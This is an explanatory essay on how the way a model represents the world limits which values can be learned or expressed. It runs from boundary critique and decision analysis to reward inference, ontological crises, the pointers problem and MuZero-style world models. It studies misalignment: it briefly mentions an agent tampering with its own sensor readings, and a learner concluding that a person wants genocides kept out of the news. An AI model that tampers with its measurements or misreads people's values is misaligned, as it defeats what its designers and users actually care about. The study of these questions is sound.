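| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people affected but not involved? | How can those people challenge the plan? | Whose idea of improvement prevails? |

People answer each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. A gap between the two answers shows where to look further. Ulrich and Reynolds find that many people prefer to begin with how things ought to be, especially in a group of strangers.

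In the 1990s, Reynolds used the questions to evaluate three projects in Botswana. All three promoted participatory planning, in which local people help to decide how to use land and other natural resources. Some of his answers were:

| Question | How it ought to be | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | The rural poor, future generations and nature | Most immediately, government departments |
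| What counts as an improvement? | Less rural poverty and healthier land | Depending on the project, high participation, more community projects or greater economic output |
| Who makes the decisions? | The people who share the land | Mainly donor agencies, through their funding |

The first project taught local officials to involve villagers in planning. Many people Reynolds consulted thought government handouts had made rural communities passive, so more participation seemed the obvious remedy. But the government was also letting private owners fence off communal land, and Reynolds cites evidence that linked fencing to rural poverty. A project judged by participation could therefore succeed while the poor lost access to land. In this report's terms, poverty was not among the project's outcomes, and its menu of actions didn't include changing the fencing policy.

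Reynolds's own boundaries are open to the same questions. He wrote the "ought" answers himself before his fieldwork, mostly from background reading. He then consulted 78 people, but he chose them to represent government departments, donors, consultants and charities. He assumed that the government would speak for the rural poor, or that the charities would if it didn't. He did record this assumption in his notes, and he invited everyone he had consulted to comment on his interim reports. Even so, the people at the top of his list of beneficiaries had little direct say in what it included.

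### Starting with values

Ralph Keeney, who ran the experiments on forgotten aims with Bond and Carlson, argues that options matter only as means to what people value (Keeney 1996). Thinking about a decision should therefore begin with the decision maker's own values, an approach he calls *value-focused thinking*. His 1992 book of the same name explains how to organise and measure aims, and then how to create options.

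The ambulance dispatcher could follow the method like this:

1. She writes down everything she wants from the service, such as short waits, more survivors, less pain and fair treatment for the villages.
2. She asks why each item matters. Short waits matter mostly because patients survive and suffer less, so they are a means. Survival matters in itself.
3. She picks a measure for each aim that matters in itself, such as survivors per hundred calls.
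4. She takes these aims one at a time and looks for ways to achieve them. Asking what else could keep village patients alive may lead her to Plan D, the volunteers with defibrillators, although no ambulance would arrive any sooner.
5. Only then does she compare the plans.

Keeney's interviews with executives at Seagate Software are an example of the early steps. He and Tim McDaniels also used the approach at BC Hydro, a Canadian electricity company, to set out the aims that should guide its strategic decisions.

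There is fairly good evidence that using aims to generate options helps. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of decisions that mattered to the participants. Unaided, people thought of fewer than half of their options, and the ones they missed were on average as good as the ones they found. When prompted with aims, they thought of more and better options. According to *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?*, such prompts can replace experience in some kinds of decision, partly because they lead people to consider more aims while looking for options.

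A person with better options can still make a bad decision. But when she is deciding mainly for herself, the quality of her options is close to what one would want to know.

The claim that representation shapes values assumes that somebody first lists the outcomes and options, then ranks the outcomes. Keeney reverses this order. If people can follow his steps, a ready-made list need not limit what they care about.

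However, Keeney (2021) says to define the decision before listing the aims. Training volunteers is an answer if the dispatcher defines her decision as "how can we keep patients alive until they reach hospital?", but not if she defines it as "where should the crews wait?", however carefully she lists her aims. To choose between those definitions, she already needs some idea of what matters and what she can change.

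The method also takes for granted whose values go on the list. Keeney writes that a company's stated values define everything about a decision that "the business cares about". The villagers' fear of a forty-minute wait belongs on the list only if the ambulance service cares about that fear, or if someone invites the villagers to help write the list.

### When the goal changes along the way

Even a team that starts from a goal may change it while trying to make it measurable. Passi and Barocas (2019) describe such a case in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them spent six months with the data science team of a large American internet company, working as a data scientist and conducting more than 50 interviews. They call the company DataVector and one of its subsidiaries CarCorp.

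CarCorp collected the details of people with poor or limited credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. A manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so dealers would keep buying them. The staff disagreed about what quality meant, but settled on defining it as whether a dealer could finance the person. Dealers had different rules, so the team planned to predict which dealer was most likely to finance each lead.

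Few dealers had told CarCorp whom they financed, so the team turned to credit scores. CarCorp couldn't get exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent. It had approximate ranges for about 100,000 people, a tenth of its leads, but its suppliers divided the ranges differently. The business analysts then suggested simply counting anyone with a score above 500 as a good lead, because market research and trade wisdom indicated that such people were much more likely to get a loan. The team adopted this definition, but its best models predicted who had a score above 500 only slightly better than a coin toss, and the company halted the project.

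The two definitions would have treated borrowers differently. Suppose a woman has a score of 480 and a nearby dealer often lends to people like her. The first system could send her details to that dealer, while the second would reject her. Suppose another woman has a score of 520 but belongs to a group that dealers have unfairly turned away. The first system might learn the dealers' prejudice, while the second would send her details to a dealer. Passi and Barocas don't think either is obviously worse. They report that the staff didn't explicitly debate the ethics of either version, and that the available data, the cost of buying more and the needs of the business had much more influence.

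This is evidence against the view that people always choose categories to suit their values. Nobody at CarCorp seems to have thought 500 was a morally important number. But the company wanted to keep its dealers throughout, which helps explain why both definitions concerned whether a dealer would lend, not whether the loan would be good for the borrower. Passi and Barocas chose this project because the process was especially visible in it, though they saw similar patterns in other projects at the company.

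Passi and Barocas also discuss American universities that use data to decide how to spend scholarship money. A university could give one poor student $20,000 a year, or offer $5,000 each to four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. The four would pay the remaining $15,000 each, bringing in $240,000 over four years. One writer they cite blames the university's goal, and another blames data mining for making the question attractive. Passi and Barocas think both writers overlook the work between setting the goal and mining the data, when staff decide what to predict and what counts as a good student.

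Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, looked at researchers who do have an ethical goal, which is to make machine learning fair. They describe five "abstraction traps":

- *Framing:* modelling only part of the system that is supposed to be fair.
- *Portability:* reusing a tool in a setting where its assumptions no longer hold.
- *Formalism:* treating a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of fairness.
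- *Ripple effects:* overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it.
- *Solutionism:* assuming that the best solution must involve technology.

Pretrial risk scores illustrate the framing trap. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two racial groups. If a judge follows every recommendation for the first group but releases half of those flagged in the second, the court detains 20 people from the first group and 10 from the second. The tool guarantees equal treatment only in its recommendations because its model leaves out the judge's decisions.

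The ripple-effect trap bears more directly on values. Criminal punishment has several aims, including deterrence, rehabilitation and confining dangerous people. If judges start to see a score for dangerousness at sentencing but none for the other aims, they may come to care more about dangerousness. Selbst and colleagues present this as a risk that needs study. If it happens, the representation will have changed people's existing values as well as limiting what an objective can express.

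They mainly advise drawing the model's boundary around people as well as software, with at least one human or institutional element inside it. They accept that nobody can include everything, and recommend not building the tool when the missing parts matter too much. They also warn that researchers who consult only the groups they already know can become "accidental kingmakers".

### Keeping things off the menu

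CarCorp's staff seem to have adopted their categories without planning to, but people can also limit the options on purpose. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power".

For example, suppose the voters in a county want five ambulances and dislike having too many as much as having too few. An official who wants nine can propose one number, which the voters must accept or reject. If rejection means closing the service, they will accept nine, because nine is four away from what they want and zero is five away. If rejection means keeping the four ambulances they have, they will reject anything above six. The voters have the same values in both cases. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed such offers in 1978.

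In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out that some issues never reach a vote. They imagined a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal or expects nobody to support him. A researcher who studied only the meeting's decisions would find no conflict. Critics replied that silence is hard to interpret, because people also keep quiet when they are content. To tell the difference, a researcher needs other evidence, such as complaints people make in private.

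Officials in Botswana might have kept fencing off the list of options, or everyone might have assumed that the policy was fixed. People can use Ulrich's questions to raise such an issue, but the questions can't make a ministry discuss it. Systems Thinking Alliance's *Critical systems heuristics* draws on case studies to argue that the method often needs a public sphere strong enough to overcome existing power. In a reply to a reader, Ulrich accepts that argument isn't always enough and that people also need ways to impose consequences for irresponsible behaviour.

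### Who decides who decides?

All these remedies leave open who chooses the participants. If the ambulance service holds a meeting to decide what its model should include, somebody has to decide whom to invite. That person could hold an earlier meeting to discuss the invitations, but then somebody would have to decide whom to invite to that one too. Ulrich recognises this difficulty and says that choosing the stakeholders is itself a boundary judgment in need of criticism.

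He thinks no method can identify the correct boundary, so choosing one to act on is "a question of legitimacy rather than of validity". He would have democratic institutions make that choice once people understand what each proposal leaves out. This doesn't quite end the regress, because democracies also draw boundaries around who can vote. A county's voters don't include the tourists who have heart attacks there, or the children who will need ambulances in thirty years.

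In practice, though, the regress may do less harm than it seems to. A meeting can find a serious omission even if the guest list is imperfect. One villager who has waited forty minutes for an ambulance could be enough to show that "late" covers too wide a range of delays. It probably matters more that people who weren't invited can reopen the question later, and that those who run the model are able and willing to change it.

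The wording of the questions also affects who can take part. A master's student who had used them in interviews told Ulrich that people liked the idea but found the wording inaccessible. Ulrich disagreed, saying that most people manage well with a short version. But when Ulrich and Reynolds worked with the Makushi, an indigenous people in Guyana, they had to translate the questions into shorter, more familiar terms.

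Testing whether boundary critique improves decisions is harder than testing Keeney's prompts. Researchers comparing results with and without it must choose a measure of improvement, and what that measure should be is one of Ulrich's twelve questions. If the discussion persuades an ambulance service to count survivors instead of arrivals within eight minutes, the service might do worse on the old measure but better on the new one. Researchers could reduce this problem by agreeing on several measures in advance with people on all sides, including some who won't attend the discussion.

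Reynolds saw the comments and discussion his reports provoked as key to successful evaluation. That is uncomfortably close to counting participation, the measure he had criticised in the first Botswana project. A more demanding test would have been to return some years later and check whether the rural poor still had access to the land.

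## Can values be carried from one set of categories to another?

People who help build a model can tell its designers what they care about, but a program that learns someone's values by watching her choices has to guess which options she thought she had and how she understood the situation. If it guesses wrong, it can learn the wrong values even if its observations are accurate. An agent that replaces its own categories has a similar problem, because its objective ranks outcomes that its new model may not contain.

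### Inferring values from choices

A choice is evidence of someone's values only relative to the options they rejected. Buying expensive peanuts suggests a taste for them if a cheaper pack was on the shelf, but not if the shop had nothing else.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study a standard formula for this kind of learning. If *θ* is a reward function the person might have, *c* is her choice and *C* is the menu the learner thinks she chose from, then

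P(*θ* | *c*, *C*) ∝ P(*θ*) × exp(*β*·*r*_θ(*c*)) / Σ exp(*β*·*r*_θ(*c*′))

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the sum covers every option *c*′ on the menu. P(*θ*) is the probability the learner gave to *θ* beforehand, and the fraction is the chance that someone with that reward function would choose *c*. The number *β* measures how reliably people pick the better option. At zero they choose at random.

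In the paper's example, a robot watches a woman buy peanuts. The shop has a cheap pack in dull packaging and an expensive one in flashy packaging with fewer peanuts, and she notices only the flashy one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot initially thinks she is equally likely to be a bargain hunter, who values the cheap pack at 2 and the flashy one at 1, or a lover of packaging, who values them the other way round. If the robot assumes she compared both packs, then with *β* = 1 it calculates that a bargain hunter would buy the flashy one 27% of the time and a lover of packaging 73% of the time. It is therefore 73% sure that she loves packaging after one purchase, and over 99% sure after five. A robot that knew she had noticed only the flashy pack would learn nothing from these purchases and stay at 50%.

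Philosophers may disagree about whether the cheap pack was one of her options, but for this inference it only matters whether she considered it.

Freedman and colleagues sort menu errors into five classes. They leave out cases where the person does something outside the robot's assumed menu, because the robot can then detect its mistake and fall back on safe behaviour. They tested each class 24 times with simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids containing lava. The last column shows the average true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that saw the same choice and had the real menu.

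| Class | Could the person choose the best option? | Menu the robot assumed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Left out some real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Added options she didn't have | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Left out some and added others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Added options she didn't have | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Left out some and added others | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every class, so most errors were too small to change what the robot did. The losses in A1 and A2 cancel exactly, because swapping the real menu with the assumed one turns an A1 error into an A2 error with the opposite effect. Freedman and colleagues proved that such errors do no harm on average if the person would make the same choice from either menu and each error is as likely as the same error with the menus swapped. A robot that consistently overestimates what people notice doesn't meet the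 second condition.

B3 errors can lead the robot to learn the opposite of what a person prefers. Suppose a person can demonstrate only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the slightly better one. The robot doesn't know about the worse route and wrongly thinks she could have taken several shorter routes with less lava. Her choice is then the worst of the routes the robot considers, so it concludes that she prefers lava and long routes.

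The paper suggests that designers assume a large menu, since this makes B3 errors less likely. The averages support that advice, but most of the menus were random. The peanut error comes from assuming too large a menu, and it reverses the woman's values because she noticed only one pack and the robot's list has nothing worse than that pack. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot thought she had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. That extra route led to a loss of 0.666, about three times the average for its class.

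### Inferring concepts along with values

People also plan with simplified pictures of their surroundings, as Ho's maze experiments found. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens when a learner ignores this. The usual method looks for the reward function *R* that best explains a person's path, assuming that she planned with the true transition probabilities *T*. Rane and colleagues let the learner infer her simplified version, *T*̃, at the same time:

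P(*R*, *T*̃ | path) ∝ P(path | *R*, *T*̃) × P(*R*, *T*̃)

In their example, a woman wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach by walking through an unlocked building, but she thinks all the buildings are locked, so she goes to the restaurant. A learner that assumes she knows the way will conclude that she prefers fast food.

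They also give an upper limit on the reward the learner can lose by ignoring her concepts. The limit is the largest difference between *T* and *T*̃, multiplied by the largest possible reward and by γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. Since γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, the limit grows quickly as future rewards count for more. The actual loss may be much smaller.

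Rane and colleagues then simulated people walking through three mazes with two goals, one pink and one yellow. Some of the simulated people didn't realise that they could pass through pale squares in the walls. One of them preferred the pink goal, but only one maze had a route to it that avoided those squares, so she went to the yellow goal in the other two. The usual method inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow. The joint method correctly inferred that she preferred pink, because ignorance of the pale squares explained all three paths. In the other situations, the two methods did about equally well.

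A hundred people watched the same paths. In the difficult case, 70% worked out that the walker preferred pink, while 98% or 99% answered correctly in each of the other cases. The researchers had told them that walkers might overlook the pale squares, so the study is better evidence that people can reason about someone else's concepts than that they do so unprompted. The researchers had also told the program which feature a walker might miss, and they acknowledge that real settings have countless such features.

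Rane and colleagues begin with a stronger claim, that a person's concepts limit what she can value. Their simulations don't test this claim, because the walker's concepts changed only her path. She valued the pink goal just as much when she couldn't see how to reach it.

### Extending values to new cases

De Font-Reaulx argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about much more than they can show through their actions, so even a learner that interprets every choice correctly has to predict the rest. Its predictions depend on which things it considers similar. For example, if a robot's owner scolds it for stealing sweets, it should also avoid other things she would consider harmful, without having to try each one.

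Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether human-like judgments of similarity help a program learn human values. They collected people's moral ratings of 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. They also collected judgments of how similar the actions were, both from people and from twenty language models. A simple program then learned the moral ratings by trial and error, using one language model's fixed similarity judgments. It practised on 25 of the actions and then had to choose among the other 25.

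The more closely a model's similarity judgments matched people's, the fewer immoral actions the program took while learning and the better it did on new actions. Wynn and colleagues found broadly the same pattern for ten kinds of rating, including honesty and fairness. The exception was how difficult an action would be, where human-like judgments gave no significant advantage on new actions, and they suspect this is because difficulty depends too much on the individual. Human-like similarity was also not the best guide when the program had to learn how many characters long each description was.

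This comparison can't show that similarity judgments caused the difference, because language models with more human-like judgments may also have been better in other ways. In an earlier simulation, Wynn and colleagues corrupted the similarities directly, and performance fell as the corruption increased. With enough corruption, the program did worse than one that ignored similarity. But they had calculated the uncorrupted similarities from the moral scores the program had to learn, so the result was partly built in.

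### When an agent's own categories change

An agent that improves its model of the world may have to reinterpret its objective. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) describes an agent that aims to keep a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, its utility function no longer applies to anything. He calls this an *ontological crisis*, after "ontology", the set of things that exist in a model.

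A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the objective in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and an agent that cares only about readings may tamper with them.

His solution is to translate each new state into old ones. The map φ gives, for each new state *s*, a probability for each old state *o*, and the new utility is the average

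*U*′(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) · *U*(*o*)

To find φ, his program searches for two maps between the models, one in each direction, that let either model be used in place of the other. If the agent translates a new state into old ones, predicts an action's effect with the old model and translates the prediction back, it should get nearly the same result as the new model. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensor readings.

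For example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right and can see when it is at either end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The program matches the two ends to the old ends, the second place to the old second place, and the fourth to the old third. The middle place is two steps from both ends, which was true of no old place. The old second place was two steps from the right-hand end and the old third was two steps from the left, so the program matches the middle place to each with a probability of about a half. The right-hand end keeps its utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, as one would hope. If the old utilities had been 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, the new ones would be about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

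De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and movements stay the same.

A faithful translation can also preserve the old model's omissions. Suppose the ambulance dispatcher's program starts to record waits in minutes. If φ maps both a ten-minute wait and a forty-minute wait to "late", the two waits still get the same utility. The dispatcher could remember that she disliked lateness because patients die, and rank the waits accordingly, but a program that has only the old objective can't do this.

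Critics have pointed out that many new utility functions are consistent with an old one, and that choosing between them requires further preferences. For instance, if a robot that avoids risks with one resource discovers a second, its old objective doesn't determine whether it should be equally careful with the new one. Its designers could tell it to prefer simple or smooth extensions of its old values, but that would be another value judgment.

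Another objection is that an agent may never replace one set of categories with another all at once. If designers write its objective and its initial beliefs in the same terms, it can't abandon those terms. It will either describe new discoveries in the old terms or become increasingly confused. Its utility function will still apply, though perhaps no longer to what the designers had in mind. An agent may also use several models at once. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that limited computing power forces agents to rely mostly on rough models and switch to more accurate ones when necessary, even though the models don't match perfectly and may contradict each other. On this view, agents translate between models as a routine part of thinking.

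### Becoming aware of new possibilities

Decision theorists have studied a related change called *growing awareness*. Ordinary Bayesian learning can rule out possibilities an agent has already considered, but it can't add new ones. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, allow for additions by building states out of actions and consequences. Each state specifies what every action would lead to, so two actions and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Discovering a third action instead raises it to eight, because each old state splits in two. Their examples include syphilis, which was a new consequence of sex for Europeans after Columbus's voyage, and nuclear fission, which was a new way to produce electricity and explosions.

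Their rule for beliefs, *reverse Bayesianism*, preserves the relative probabilities of the old events. If the dispatcher thinks 75% of calls are on time and 25% are late, and realises that the control room loses some calls entirely, she might give "lost" 4%. The probabilities of "on time" and "late" become 72% and 24%, still three to one. The rule doesn't determine the 4%. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) note that it leaves the new probabilities partly open, and propose an extra assumption to narrow them down.

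Karni and Vierø assume that discovering new actions or consequences never changes how a person ranks gambles over the old consequences, so their theory preserves old values by assumption. It doesn't determine how bad a new consequence is, so a European who first heard of syphilis had to judge that for himself.

*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson 2021) argues that even the rule for beliefs fails in general. Imagine someone who knows that tonight's film is in French or German and is either a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that the language could be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects easy language, which she associates with thrillers. She now considers a thriller more likely relative to a comedy than she did before, and this doesn't seem irrational.

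A defender of the rule could say that the person's awareness first grew in line with it, and that she then made an ordinary inference. Steele and Stefánsson call this artificial, because nothing prompted a separate second step. They conclude that a new distinction can change how a person understands the old possibilities, which leaves no general way to separate the beliefs it affects from those it doesn't. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also divides the process into two stages, but in his version the person first revises the set of possibilities and then assigns probabilities to the new ones. Schipper (2025) suggests that someone who slightly doubts her old beliefs may drop them altogether when she becomes aware of something new, and that this may apply to transformative experiences.

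The same thing can happen to preferences. The filmgoer may have ranked French comedies above French thrillers until she realised that comedies tend to depend on wordplay she can't follow. Someone who thinks values come first could reply that she wanted an enjoyable evening all along, and that "French comedy" was only a means to it. That reply works in her case because she can say what the old category was for.

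### What human categories refer to

The learner's problem and the changing agent's problem both arise when an AI with its own model of the world tries to serve a person who has a different one. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* starts from the fact that people mostly care about things they infer and don't directly observe, such as whether a stranger is happy. Statisticians call these things *latent variables*. People also want the stranger to actually be happy, not just seem happy.

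In his example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. One world contains a genocide in a remote country, but she doesn't notice it in the pictures. When a news photograph shows mass graves, she ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that she wants genocides to stay out of the news.

It seems that an AI acting for a person should go by the real state of the world rather than her estimates of it. But some of her categories may not correspond to anything real. If she cares about the happiness of ghosts, and there are no ghosts, it's unclear what would satisfy that wish. The AI can adopt her model and make bad predictions, or it can use its own better model, in which the things she values may be undefined. The *pointers problem* is to find out which things in the world, if any, a person's categories refer to.

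A commenter on the post argues that the AI should learn how people would want their values translated, rather than rely on an outside formula. People have often discovered that something they valued wasn't real, and their views about how to respond are themselves values the AI should learn.

Another reply is that a capable AI will know what people mean by their words, so it can find the right categories from what they say. This is plausible for everyday words, which language models already explain well. But the AI's idea of a fusion power plant might leave out safety features that people take for granted. Knowing what someone means also doesn't give the AI a reason to act on it.

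### Do different minds share categories?

The pointers problem would be easier if different minds tended to form the same categories. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that most human concepts summarise the information about a part of the world that is relevant to things far from it, and that a wide range of minds arrive at roughly the same summaries.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem that supports part of this. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two distant patches of gas in a container. Each agent explains the connection between the patches with some hidden quantity, and anyone who knows that quantity can learn nothing more about one patch from the other. The first agent uses temperature, which can be worked out from either patch alone and is therefore information the patches share. The second agent's quantity has to account for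 everything the patches share, so it must determine the temperature.

The theorem also has a converse. If the first agent's concept can't be worked out from each patch alone, there is no guarantee that it carries over to the second agent's categories, because the second agent might use the complete state of one patch as its hidden quantity. If the conditions hold only approximately, both results still hold approximately. For example, the bias of a coin is nearly a shared concept for two batches of a thousand flips, since either batch gives a close estimate of it, but not for two batches of three flips.

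The guarantee holds only if the agents agree on how to divide the world into parts, and in many situations no concept meets its conditions. Wentworth and Lorell say that even when one does, the agents still have to find out which words refer to it. Some things people care about also seem to depend on convention. An agent that only wants to predict how patients fare doesn't need a category with a cutoff at exactly eight minutes, but an agent that wants to predict what ambulance managers write would need it.

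The evidence on actual minds is mixed. Wentworth and Lorell argue that babies must already have picked out most of the things a word could mean, because they learn new words from a handful of examples. Researchers have found apparent human concepts inside neural networks and have merged parts of different networks. Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. But the language models in the moral learning experiments varied in how closely their similarity judgments matched people's, and Wynn and colleagues cite several studies in which machine learning models did not naturally form human-like representations.

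*Natural Abstractions*, by Chan, Lang and Jenner, reviews Wentworth's earlier work and criticises its lack of major experiments, its reliance on infinitely large systems and its dependence on the choice of variables. The 2025 theorem addresses the criticism about infinite systems by covering finite systems and approximate concepts. It addresses the criticism about variables only by assuming that the agents divide the world in the same way.

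The networks that converge also learn from similar data. This consists of photographs, text and code that people made, at a scale people find useful, so the networks' shared categories could come from the data and not from the world itself. Comparing them with systems trained on very different data, such as raw measurements of ocean currents, would help separate these explanations. Either explanation would be fairly good news for an AI that has to understand people, provided its categories stay close to human ones as it learns things people don't know.

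## Do agents that learn their own categories escape the problem?

The hospital robot couldn't respond to whether a patient was asleep because its designers had merged "asleep" with "awake". Most current AI systems learn their categories in training instead. A *neural network* passes its input through a series of layers, which convert it into long lists of numbers called *activations*. Training adjusts how each layer does this, and the patterns that form in the activations are the network's *learned representation*. A network with a camera can learn to treat closed eyes differently from open ones even if nobody listed "asleep" as a state.

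Language models give the best reason to think that learning categories solves the problem. They train on a huge amount of human writing, which mentions nearly everything people care about. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that these models have separate internal patterns for different kinds of moral concern, and that the separation resembles the one people make when they label texts. A dispatching program built on such a model would presumably have some representation of pain, fear and unfair treatment, even if the ambulance service had only asked for arrivals within eight minutes.

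### What designers still choose

Designers of a learning system still choose its inputs, its training data, the signal it learns from, the form of its answers and the tools it can use. Any of these choices can leave something out. A robot without a camera or microphone may never get evidence of whether a patient is asleep. A forced-choice questionnaire can hide a language model's balanced answer. A dispatching program could have detailed information about volunteers with defibrillators but no way to call them.

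*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) examines how information gets into a *world model*, the part of an agent that predicts how its surroundings will change. A world model can read an object's colour from any image, but it has to remember an instruction that appears only once, and it can only infer friction from how things move. Training can't put a feature into the representation if no training signal carries information about it.

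Even when the data contain the necessary information, a network doesn't always learn it. In one of Vakalis's environments, a network trained to predict the next item in a sequence didn't learn a hidden number that governed each sequence, although the data were sufficient to work it out. Tracking that number would have reduced the total prediction error by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis added a second task, predicting the number directly, the same kind of network learned it from the same data. This analysis was exploratory and covered a single environment, but it suggests that a network can fail to learn something important to people if learning it makes little difference to the network's score.

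### Models that keep only what predicts reward

The training signal matters most when it is a single reward. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should spend it on what its planning will use. A planner repeatedly estimates how good a state is from the reward it expects now and the value of the state it expects next:

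(T_π *v*)(*s*) = E[ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ·*v*(*s*′) ]

Here π is the policy, *s*′ is the next state, *v* gives a value to every state and γ discounts the future. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and value functions if this calculation gives the same answer in both for every policy and function in the set.

For example, suppose the hospital's patient is asleep on half the robot's trips, but the robot's model predicts that the patient is never asleep. If the reward counts only speed and the robot considers only policies that ignore the patient, the false model is value equivalent to the true one. Once the hospital adds its penalty of 4 for fast trips past a sleeping patient, the false model still predicts that always going fast will earn an average of 2 per trip, but it will earn 0.

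Grimm and colleagues proved that fewer models qualify as the set of policies and functions grows, until only the true model remains. They also give an upper limit on how many of a model's numbers remain free. With four states and two actions, the robot's transition probabilities have 24 free numbers. If the model must be right about both actions, two independent value functions leave at most 16 free, three leave at most 8, and four leave none. An agent with more purposes therefore needs a more accurate model. As with bisimulation, what an agent can safely ignore depends on the reward.

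Value-equivalent models are meant to have an advantage over models trained to predict every transition. In experiments by Grimm and colleagues, they led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes how they avoid modelling irrelevant parts of the environment.

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero converts what it observes into a hidden state, then predicts how possible actions would change that state. Training adjusts the whole network to predict the next reward, the value of the position and the moves that a search would recommend. The hidden state doesn't have to match the real state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen. MuZero matched the superhuman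 play of an earlier program, AlphaZero, at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

A hospital robot trained like MuZero on speed alone would not need to record whether the patient is asleep, but it might do so anyway, since training doesn't necessarily remove unneeded information. Vakalis measured how much of this information remains in a controlled case. The images contained four slowly changing quantities that mattered to the task and a much more prominent distraction. A simple test could recover about 85% of the variation in the four quantities from the images themselves. After the network had trained to predict one value based on them, a similar test recovered only 10% from its internal state. After the network had trained to predict all four, the test recovered 76.5%.

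As Vakalis increased the number of independent predictions from one to four, the number of quantities the network kept also rose from one to four. Giving more weight to a single prediction couldn't replace the missing ones. But when the network could already learn the quantities by reconstructing its images, a single reward was enough. The network therefore loses quantities because it is trained on reward alone, and designers can reduce this loss by training it to predict other things too.

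### Changing the objective later

If the hospital starts penalising noise, its engineers could retrain only the part of the network that calculates reward from the hidden state, but that would fail if the hidden state didn't distinguish sleeping patients from awake ones. If they retrained the whole network, it could learn the distinction, because the camera still records the patient. The hand-built robot can't learn it until somebody rewrites its states.

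A new objective can also expose errors in what the agent did learn. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Each agent's model predicted a policy's value less accurately the more that policy differed from the one that had collected the model's training data. The objective stayed the same in these tests, but a new one would often call for unfamiliar behaviour, where the model is least accurate.

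Letting a changing reward shape the representation can help destroy the distinctions the reward depends on. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) describes a robot that learns its reward from demonstrations while it learns to act. When the part of the network that interprets observations was also trained on errors in predicting reward and value, the internal state collapsed in four of five runs. During the collapse, the learned reward didn't distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own attempts, and the total number of successes fell by more than half.

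One remedy is to give the network categories that several tasks can share. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) makes reward depend only on a set of symbols inside the learned state. Its agents can then adapt to a new reward without more experience, provided the new reward uses the same symbols. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) groups situations by predicted outcomes that matter for reward but aren't specific to one task. Both methods make learned categories more reusable, but in the hospital example, noise or sleep would still have to be among the symbols or outcomes.

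### Agents with many goals

An agent that can pursue many different goals has to know much more about its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a version of this for agents that receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. A goal may have up to *n* steps, and the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. Anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for various goals can then estimate the probability *P* of any transition, with an error of at most

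√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

If a transition has a 50% chance of happening and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible, the error is at most 0.24 when *n* is 11 and 0.07 when *n* is 101.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose the hospital robot can aim for "at most *k* of the next 100 trips pass a sleeping patient" or "more than *k* do", and its first move shows which it has chosen. If it switches from the second aim to the first when *k* reaches about 50, it must have learned that the patient is asleep about half the time.

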